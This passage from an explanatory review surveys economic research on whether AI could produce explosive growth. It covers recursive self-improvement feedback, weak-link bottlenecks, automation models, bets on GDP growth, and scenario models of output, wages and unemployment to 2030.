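Ord also doubts that feedback would produce a true singularity. Designing, training and testing a new AI system takes time, which he calls the generation time. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve can follow one another in a year, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. The equation above builds in this shrinkage by letting improvements feed back continuously.

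Growth could still be extremely fast without a singularity. Ord gives the example of $dA/dt = A\log A$, in which the growth rate increases exponentially but technology stays finite at every date. He says he knows of nobody in the field who expects a real quantity to become infinite. For the economy, the useful question is how far growth would rise before training time, experiments or physical limits held it back.

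### Is feedback in AI research strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the feedback at AI companies directly. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale.

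AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above one. The first is the return to research, which the paper sets at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the input into AI research have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which the paper estimates at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the capability index. The third is the extra research output a company gets when its AI improves by one point. Given the first two values, this must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

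To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, below the threshold.

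The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because the engineers were judging their own work. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Labour is also only one input into AI research, so research output rises by less than engineers' productivity does.

But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and recent improvements have probably helped more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added more than 15 percent. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. If research input still tripled, the higher estimate would lower the threshold to about 7 percent,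 and feedback would already be strong enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If research input is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration is therefore the best reading of the data they have, but reasonable changes to one or two inputs would reverse it. They say the feedback is strengthening and that they cannot rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research.

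An acceleration might also be brief or confined to AI research. Some software has little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Better algorithms may also help only on larger computers, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found for much past progress, so a fixed stock of chips would eventually limit progress. And AI could become much better at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as quickly at the work most of the economy needs, in which case GDP growth might change very little. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term.

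### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the economics of climate change, looked for signs of explosive growth in the wider economy. The growth models he starts from predict that if machines were becoming close substitutes for workers, growth would speed up, owners of capital would receive a rising share of income, and computers and software would make up a rapidly rising share of the capital stock.

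In Trammell and Korinek's summary of his results, capital and labour still complement each other, growth is not rising, and information technology's share of capital is not soaring. Capital's share of income has risen modestly, but other causes easily explain that. One of the two has since extended the analysis to 2025 without changing these conclusions, and found little sign in robot and computer supply chains that machines are starting to reproduce themselves. The recent record low in America's labour share fits the models' prediction, but the change is small and has several possible causes.

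These tests are good evidence that an explosion driven by production has not begun. Self-reproducing machines would need factories, power stations and mines, which would show up in investment figures long before growth reached 30 percent. The tests are much weaker evidence against an explosion that begins in AI research, because it could take place within a few companies and affect national statistics only late. The tests would also miss a slow singularity, since growth with an exponent of 1.2 would look almost normal for decades.

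### Ten thousand years of growth

Some economists expect growth to accelerate because it has done so before. Michael Kremer (1993) found that for most of the last million years, the world's population grew faster as it became larger. He argued that more people have more ideas, which let the world feed more people. David Roodman (2020) found that the pattern was roughly hyperbolic, the shape that the research equation produces when its combined exponent is above one. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used this history to ask whether world output might grow more than 30 percent a year at some time before 2100.

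Anyone making such an argument has to explain why growth in the leading economies then stayed at about 2 percent for 150 years. On a hyperbolic path with an exponent of 2, it would have doubled to 4 percent in the first 25 years. Davidson points to the demographic transition, in which people began to have fewer children as they became richer. More ideas no longer led to more people, so the feedback loop broke. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises his proposal that AI could restore the loop, with more ideas leading to more AI systems and more AI systems leading to more ideas.

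This explanation is plausible and consistent with the research equation. It also counters the objection that growth will stay at 2 percent because it has been there for so long. That steady growth came after the loop had broken. But history is weak evidence about what happens next. Figures for world output before about 1800 are rough reconstructions, and a few sudden jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, could produce a similar curve without any continuous law. Even if Kremer's loop was real, it worked through people who could do every task in the economy. AI would restore it only if machines could do the same.

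### The objections together

Epoch AI's review *Explosive Growth from AI*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, weighs the case for explosive growth against nine objections. The case starts from the premise that a shortage of workers limits growth and that AI could remove that limit.

The objections they consider include regulation, bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of making AI do what its users want, slow automation and physical limits. They judge that most of these are unlikely to be decisive. Regulation is one of the harder objections to dismiss, because economists cannot use a growth equation to predict what governments will allow. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Physical limits are a weaker objection to explosive growth this century, because so much energy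 remains unused, but they do count against the idea that such growth could last.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They think high confidence is unwarranted because there are many plausible counterarguments and no watertight model of growth. Since their estimate requires both automation and explosive growth, they must think explosive growth is at least as likely as not once AI can do most human work.

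## How much do tasks that resist automation slow growth?

A few tasks that machines cannot do, which economists call weak links, could hold growth back for decades even if AI became extremely good at everything else. In the usual model, free and unlimited software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, and machines that did half of all tasks for free would only double its output. How much weak links slow growth depends on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks and on how easily one task can replace another, which nobody has measured for the tasks AI may take over.

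### The value of doing some tasks perfectly

The idea of weak links goes back to a model Michael Kremer published in 1993. According to Conversable Economist, part of his inspiration was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring leaked in cold weather. One bad seal was enough to destroy the shuttle, however well the other parts worked.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much an economy with weak links would gain if machines did some of its tasks perfectly. They use the same kind of formula as the restaurant example earlier, but with many tasks:

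$$Y = \left[\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of task $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If $\sigma$ is below one, $\rho$ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks towards zero as the amount of that task grows. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total costs. Suppose tasks with a combined cost share $s$ become free and unlimited. Their terms vanish, the sum falls to $1-s$ of its former size, and output changes by the factor

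$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = (1-s)^{1/\rho} = (1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)} .$$

With an elasticity of 0.5, the factor is $1/(1-s)$. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. The table gives the factor for larger shares and other elasticities.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, and freed workers move to other tasks |
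|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at roughly one third of GDP. They start from workers' share of GDP, which is about two thirds, and suppose that half of it pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, the value they prefer, perfect AI for all of that work would raise output by only 19 percent.

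The 19 percent gain assumes that the labour and capital used on the remaining tasks stay fixed, as if every accountant and programmer whom AI replaced stopped working. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, output would rise by the factor $(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, and the gain from automating cognitive work would be 78 percent. (The example of a 90 percent cost cut, in the discussion of Hulten's theorem, also assumed free movement.) An accountant can retrain as a nurse or an electrician, but she needs years to become good at it. The smaller figure is therefore a better guide to the first few years and the larger one to the long run.

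### What computers show about the elasticity

The table also shows how much depends on $\sigma$. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on published estimates of how easily capital can replace labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model those estimates set an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also replace workers by automating more tasks. But all the estimates come from economies in which people still did most of the thinking, so they may not apply once machines can do it.

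Computers provide another kind of evidence. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The owners of computers also don't receive a growing share of income. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen even faster. This is what the model predicts when $\sigma$ is below one. If the same happened to AI, it could be used everywhere and still account for a small part of national income, with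 most of the rest going to whatever remained scarce.

The fall in computers' share is good evidence for weak links but poor evidence that the elasticity is as low as 0.3. If computing grew a thousandfold relative to output while its share fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, and computers did the same tasks throughout, the elasticity would be about 0.95. An elasticity of 0.3 would have reduced their share almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti can explain the gap because computers also took over new tasks, which raised their share. But the share then reflects the net effect of two opposing forces, so it can't be used to measure the strength of either one.

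### Seventy years of automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the pace of growth depends on how fast machines take over tasks and how much the machines improve afterwards. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker would have improved very little.

Jones and Tonetti use American data to estimate how fast machines and people have improved at their tasks. There was no record of which tasks firms had automated, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at intervals since 1950. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining these estimates with official productivity figures, Jones and Tonetti conclude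 that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points. They also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even though the machines already in use would have kept improving.

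These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If firms automated tasks at half the rate it reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. The 87 percent also depends on the elasticity. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with 0.5, in which case productivity would have declined. On any of these figures, automation was probably important to past growth, but they are too uncertain to support precise forecasts.

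### Slow explosions

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run this feedback at two speeds. In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

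If past trends continue, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster scenario, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In newer figures that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the faster scenario is 13 percent in 2040, while the slower scenario changes little. The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate in recent years, so its dates are too early even if the rest is right.

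Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still do some work for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. But if automation continues at its historical pace, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so an economist could not tell from growth figures for most of this century which path the economy was on.

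Jones and Tonetti do not rerun these simulations with other elasticities. They do give a rough formula for the strength of the feedback,

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3\%} ,$$

where $x$ is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5 percent is people's own rate of improvement, and 3 percent is initial growth in total output. Growth can explode when $\Phi$ is above one, much as it can when the combined exponent in the research equation is above one. With $x$ at 1.7 percent and $\sigma$ at 0.3, $\Phi$ is about 1. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 and changing nothing else gives 1.3, which is enough for an explosion. But if income per person starts out growing at 2 percent, the formula for the time to a singularity puts it more than 160 years away. The speed of automation matters more in the near term. With $x$ at 4 percent, as in the computer industry,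 $\Phi$ is about 2 even with the lower elasticity.

Jones summarises the argument as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that the dangers may arrive sooner because of weak links, since an attacker can do great harm by damaging just one.

### Bottlenecks in research

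Research has its own weak links, such as laboratory experiments and clinical trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a 2025 working paper by Benjamin Jones that Jones and Tonetti cite, suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even if AI automates research. Like Jones and Tonetti, he reasons from each task's cost share, so their formula can illustrate his point.

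Suppose 30 percent of the cost of developing medicines goes to thinking, reading and calculating, and the rest to laboratory work and clinical trials. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, free and unlimited thinking would produce 43 percent more medicines. Time can be a tighter limit than cost. If a medicine takes two years to design and eight to test, instant design would shorten the wait only from ten years to eight.

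Under the same formula, AI raises research output more by doing many tasks fairly well than by doing a few brilliantly. AI that was infinitely productive at a tenth of research tasks would raise output by 11 percent. AI that only doubled productivity would raise output by 33 percent if it did so in half of the tasks, and by 82 percent if it did so in nine tenths of them. A system that solves famous mathematical problems might therefore do less for medicine than a mediocre one that can also run a laboratory.

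But AI can improve some tasks that it does not perform. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), Charles Jones says that AI could help scientists design experiments, evaluate results and choose what to test next. If better predictions halved the number of trials that fail, each successful medicine would need far fewer trials, even if no single trial ran faster. Slow adoption delayed the gains from electricity and computers but did not cap them, so it is a different kind of obstacle from an experiment that nobody can speed up.

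### Five assumptions and a bet

Forecasts for the next 10 to 15 years have to allow for several of these obstacles at once. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas do this in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Moll and Imas (2026) are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, and they agree that a textbook growth model with plausible-looking numbers can produce an explosion. They argue that double-digit growth would need five assumptions to hold together:

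- Firms automate quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that firms have automated, and not mainly on personal services, messy jobs or goods that need scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber attacks do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

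The second assumption is the weak-link problem from the customer's side. It fails if the Baumol effect is strong, because spending then shifts to things AI has not made cheaper, perhaps childcare or a house in a good location.

The fifth assumption is stronger than theory requires, since automating production is enough for explosive growth in most standard models. It makes more sense if growth has to reach double digits by the late 2030s. In the earlier example of machines that build machines, growth took decades to become explosive unless the machines improved by about 10 percent a year, and meeting that deadline would probably require technology to improve at a similar rate.

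A list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is, and the five here are not independent. AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate most research as well. The chance that all five hold should therefore be higher than the product of their separate chances, which would be only 8 percent if each were 60 percent.

Moll and Imas call 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast and the uncertainty is enormous. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, a rate that would make people a hundred times as rich after 30 years.

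The weak-link formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, gives a rough idea of how much automation these growth rates would require. Growth of 4.7 percent for 15 years would leave output 48 percent above a 2 percent trend. To achieve that, firms would have to make about a third of the economy free, or a fifth if the workers they replaced all moved smoothly to other tasks. Growth of 10 percent would leave output at three times the trend and require making between 43 and 68 percent of the economy free. So even Moll and Imas's baseline requires a very large change. Somewhat less automation would be enough if part of the gain came from extra investment or entirely new products.

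Moll has also bet money on slower growth. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relies on a description by the economist Arnold Kling, he will pay $80,000 if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises at least 15 percent in one year by the end of 2033, and will receive $20,000 if it does not. The philosopher William MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have taken the other side. Robin Hanson sides with Moll, although his 2001 model had the economy growing at least ten times faster once machines did most jobs.

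At these stakes, Moll gains on average if the chance of such a year is below 20 percent. The bet counts growth only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession cannot decide it. But it only partly tests the argument in Moll and Imas's article, because growth of 12 percent a year until 2033 would refute the argument and Moll would still win the bet.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

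Most published replies accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the divide between economists and AI optimists largely to economists' view that weak links seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the pace of automation in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. The blogger finds much of Charles Jones's thinking sensible but thinks automation will come earlier, so he expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

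Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* challenges the idea that growth takes off only when machines do nearly everything. In Epoch's simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year once AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent. These results can be consistent with the weak-link formula. Weak links limit how much richer a given amount of automation can make people, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly firms automate. With an elasticity of 0.5, making 30 percent of the economy free raises output by 43 percent. That would add 1.2 percentage points a year to growth if it happened over 30 years, but almost 20 if it happened over two. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise list rapid automation over a brief period as one of three main causes of explosive growth. Such a burst would end unless machines kept taking over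 more tasks.

Another objection is that bottlenecks attract investment. A scarce task earns a high price, so automating it can be very profitable. Jones and Tonetti's model includes part of this effect, because firms automate more tasks as wages rise. But in their simulations each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, so inventors cannot concentrate on the most valuable bottleneck as real companies do. This probably makes the simulated acceleration too slow. Investment does not remove every bottleneck quickly, however. Self-driving cars had plenty of investors, but Jones points out that they have taken more than 20 years since the American defence agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

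Robots could remove many of the physical bottlenecks. If AI did all cognitive work for free, it would cover a third of the economy and, with an elasticity of 0.5, raise output by half. If robots extended this free automation to 90 percent of the economy, output would rise tenfold. Jones includes this possibility in his optimistic scenario, in which AI designs better robots and then controls them. Someone who expects capable robots within ten years should therefore expect much faster growth than someone who expects AI to stay on computers, even if both use the same model.

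The remaining tasks also limit growth less as automation nears completion. With the same elasticity of 0.5, going from 98 to 99 percent automation doubles output, as automating the first 50 percent did. Automating the last tasks therefore adds far more than automating the early ones, but some of the last tasks may still need people because customers want a person to do them. Computers have been better than any human at chess for years, yet Jones observes that the game has never been more popular. If enough spending goes to live music, sport and personal care, measured growth could stay slow even when machines can do everything.

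## What do scenario models say about output, wages and unemployment?

In most scenario models, AI makes the economy richer, but wages may rise, stagnate or collapse. Wages tend to rise as long as people still do important tasks that machines cannot and firms keep building machines for workers to use. If machines can do every task, a worker earns no more than the cost of having a machine do her job. In the most detailed scenarios for the United States, GDP in 2030 is 2 to 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the unemployment rate is between 4 and 12 percent.

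### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a calculation of what would follow if certain assumptions held, for example if AI did half of all office work by 2030. Unlike a forecast, it is not a claim about what is likely to happen. Economists use scenarios partly because published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude and come from different models, which makes them hard to compare. If one model can reproduce both a low and a high estimate, economists can see which assumptions separate them. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) build such a model and attach no probabilities to its results. Their co-author Peter McCrory says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that scenarios also help people plan.

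But planning also requires some idea of how likely each scenario is. In the worst of the three, unemployment is 8 percentage points above normal. A 1 percent chance of that scenario adds less than a tenth of a point to expected unemployment, while a 20 percent chance adds 1.6 points and would give a government good reason to prepare. Nothing in the method implies that the middle scenario is the most likely, though readers may assume it is. Korinek has said a little about likelihood on his own. In slides from October 2024, JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), he listed the scenarios to which he gave more than a 10 percent chance, starting with business as usual.

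### The race between automation and machines

Automation pushes wages down by taking tasks away from people, who then have to compete for the tasks that remain. It also pushes wages up in two ways. It makes goods cheaper and raises output, which increases demand for the remaining human tasks. Over time, it also makes capital more profitable, so firms build more machines and workers become scarcer relative to machines.

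*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) combines these effects in one task-based model. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task people can. The model divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises exponentially, as computing power has. New kinds of jobs do not protect workers in this model, because Korinek and Suh treat them as new combinations of old tasks. Prompt engineering, for instance, combines tasks such as reading a text and deciding whether to try again.

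The table uses their production function, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. It assumes enough machines to do nine times as much work as the whole workforce, and sets output and wages at 1 in an economy without automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 75% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
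| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Wages quadruple and then fall back to where they started while a tenth of the tasks still need people. Once more than 90 percent of tasks are automated, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can usefully employ. Some of them have to do work that machines also do, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

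Building more machines postpones the collapse in wages. With eleven times as many machines, the wage at 90 percent automation would be about 30 instead of 1. At 100 percent automation, the wage would still be 1 and output would be 100, so workers would receive 1 percent of output. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as determined by a race between automation and capital accumulation. They prove that once machines can do everything, no pattern of saving can prevent the collapse.

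They simulate four scenarios. In the first, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both keep growing at about the pace of the past century. Two others reach AGI, one within 20 years and the other within five, a range they take from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In these two, growth is about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, especially in the five-year case, and wages collapse as automation nears completion. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, perhaps most office work, but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse at first and recover once firms have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

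Wages can keep rising forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, so that automation never gets too far ahead of investment. But Korinek and Suh argue that the complexity of human tasks may have a limit, because the human brain has a finite capacity for computation. If a society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages could grow even when full automation was technically possible. Slowing automation could also bring workers large gains, though the economy would forgo a growing fraction of its potential output. If AI speeds up technological progress, wages can rise again after the collapse, because better technology raises what both workers and machines produce. Scarce minerals or land would worsen the outlook for wages.

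These results describe an average worker. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation devalues most other people's work.

### Paying workers what a computer would cost

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages would settle in the long run if AI could do any job given enough computing power. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping a country safe. Supplementary (or accessory) work can stay fixed while everything else grows. He suggests it might include hospitality, the arts, customer support and academic economics.

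As computing power grows, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people doing any part of it would hold back the rest. People may keep some of the supplementary work for good. If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as

$$Y = A\,(Q + H),$$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H$ is the computing power needed to replace every worker, and $A$ is the output from one unit of computing. The plus sign is the important part. Today people and machines make each other more productive, but in this equation workers only add to the total, as a few more data centres would.

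A worker's wage is then the cost of the computing she saves. If doing an hour of an accountant's work takes $30 worth of computing, no employer will pay her more than $30 for that hour. Her wage stays above zero because the computing has other uses and is never free. People in supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise firms would automate the work.

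Labour's share of income can be at most $H/(Q+H)$, where $Q$ is computing power and $H$ is the computing equivalent of all human brains. This maximum falls towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second for a human brain and $10^{21}$ for all existing computers. Computing power would therefore have to increase by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match eight billion brains. Workers would then receive at most half of income. If computing power doubled every ten months, as the capacity of Nvidia's chips recently has, that would take 14 to 19 years. Another five doublings, or about four years, would lower the maximum to 3 percent. The estimates for brains are very rough, but with growth this fast a tenfold error changes the date by less than three years.

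How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually, as it becomes profitable, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and only algorithms are missing, each breakthrough lets firms automate a task immediately. Some workers' wages then drop suddenly, while workers whose tasks can't yet be automated may temporarily earn a large premium.

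### Would workers gain?

Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AI, produce what people used to produce, and be better off. But his proof starts from an economy with no computing power at all. In the earlier table, full automation leaves the wage at 1 if the economy starts with no automation, but cuts it from 4 to 1 if the economy starts 75 percent automated. Workers who withdrew from a partly automated economy would need to take machines with them, and AI might have made those machines too expensive.

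Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), whom NBER invited to comment on the chapter, raise the same problem in *Discussion*. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that owners of AI systems might use their wealth to gain political power, and that workers might then not be paid what they contribute, contrary to Restrepo's assumption.

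The discussants' other objections concern what the model leaves out. Restrepo assumes that doubling labour and computing power doubles output. That assumption may fail if growth needs rare earth minerals or other materials that neither can supply. Restrepo accepts that scarce resources weaken his argument about the zone, though he expects AI to help expand their supply. The discussants also doubt that computing can replace people in work such as professional sport, where customers pay to watch human effort. They think this only slightly weakens the conclusions about growth, because an economy can keep growing without automating every task. It might still matter to athletes and other workers whose customers want a human to do the work.

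Thompson and colleagues object most fully to the assumption that computing power will keep growing. The performance of standard microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If computing becomes expensive to expand, firms may keep employing people long after AI could technically replace them, and the transition to the long run that Restrepo describes would matter more than the long run itself.

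### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues study that path over a few years. The Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, published their paper in September 2026. They divide American workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent, and everyone else, from electricians to cleaners. In their model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, and other workers feel its effects indirectly.

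The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks that AI does not improve limit total output. To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity by

$$0.6 \times \text{share of work affected} \times \text{share of it done with AI} \times \text{gain per task},$$

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. This is Hulten's theorem again, as in Acemoglu's forecast. The middle scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. (The 0.45 is a logarithm and corresponds to a productivity gain of 57 percent.) The simulations use exact solutions because this approximation becomes less accurate for large changes.

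| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | | |
| Share of human work AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
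| *Results for 2030* | | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

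The modest scenario raises total factor productivity by 0.7 percent by 2030, about as much as Acemoglu expected in ten years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition of transformative AI requires annual productivity growth to at least triple. Only the extreme scenario meets it, with growth rising from 1 percent to 7.3 percent. In the substantial scenario, growth reaches 2.3 percent.

Wages diverge because work that AI cannot do becomes the scarce input. For example, cheaper designs and faster permits could increase construction and raise builders' pay. Laid-off office workers would compete for those jobs and hold wages down, but an accountant would need more than a month to become an electrician. In the extreme scenario, switching occupations is about four times as hard as normal, which keeps many people unemployed.

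All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates and hardly diverge before 2028, so the small effects in today's employment figures are consistent with any of them.

### Capital, wages and compensation

The results for wages depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the price of renting capital rises by 1 percent, the capital stock grows by 3 percent. They chose a fairly high number because data centres take only a year or two to build and can attract money from all over the world. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher. If the supply of capital were unlimited at today's return, the average wage would be 30 percent higher than without AI.

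The wage estimate may be too high, because the model may understate the return to capital, and a higher return would leave less for wages. Under the Ramsey rule, people who expect to be much richer soon will save only for a high return. With $\gamma$ at 1, an increase in consumption growth from 2 to 15 percent would raise the return by 13 percentage points. In the extreme scenario, the return rises by less than two points, from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including this link could raise the return substantially, and they plan to add it.

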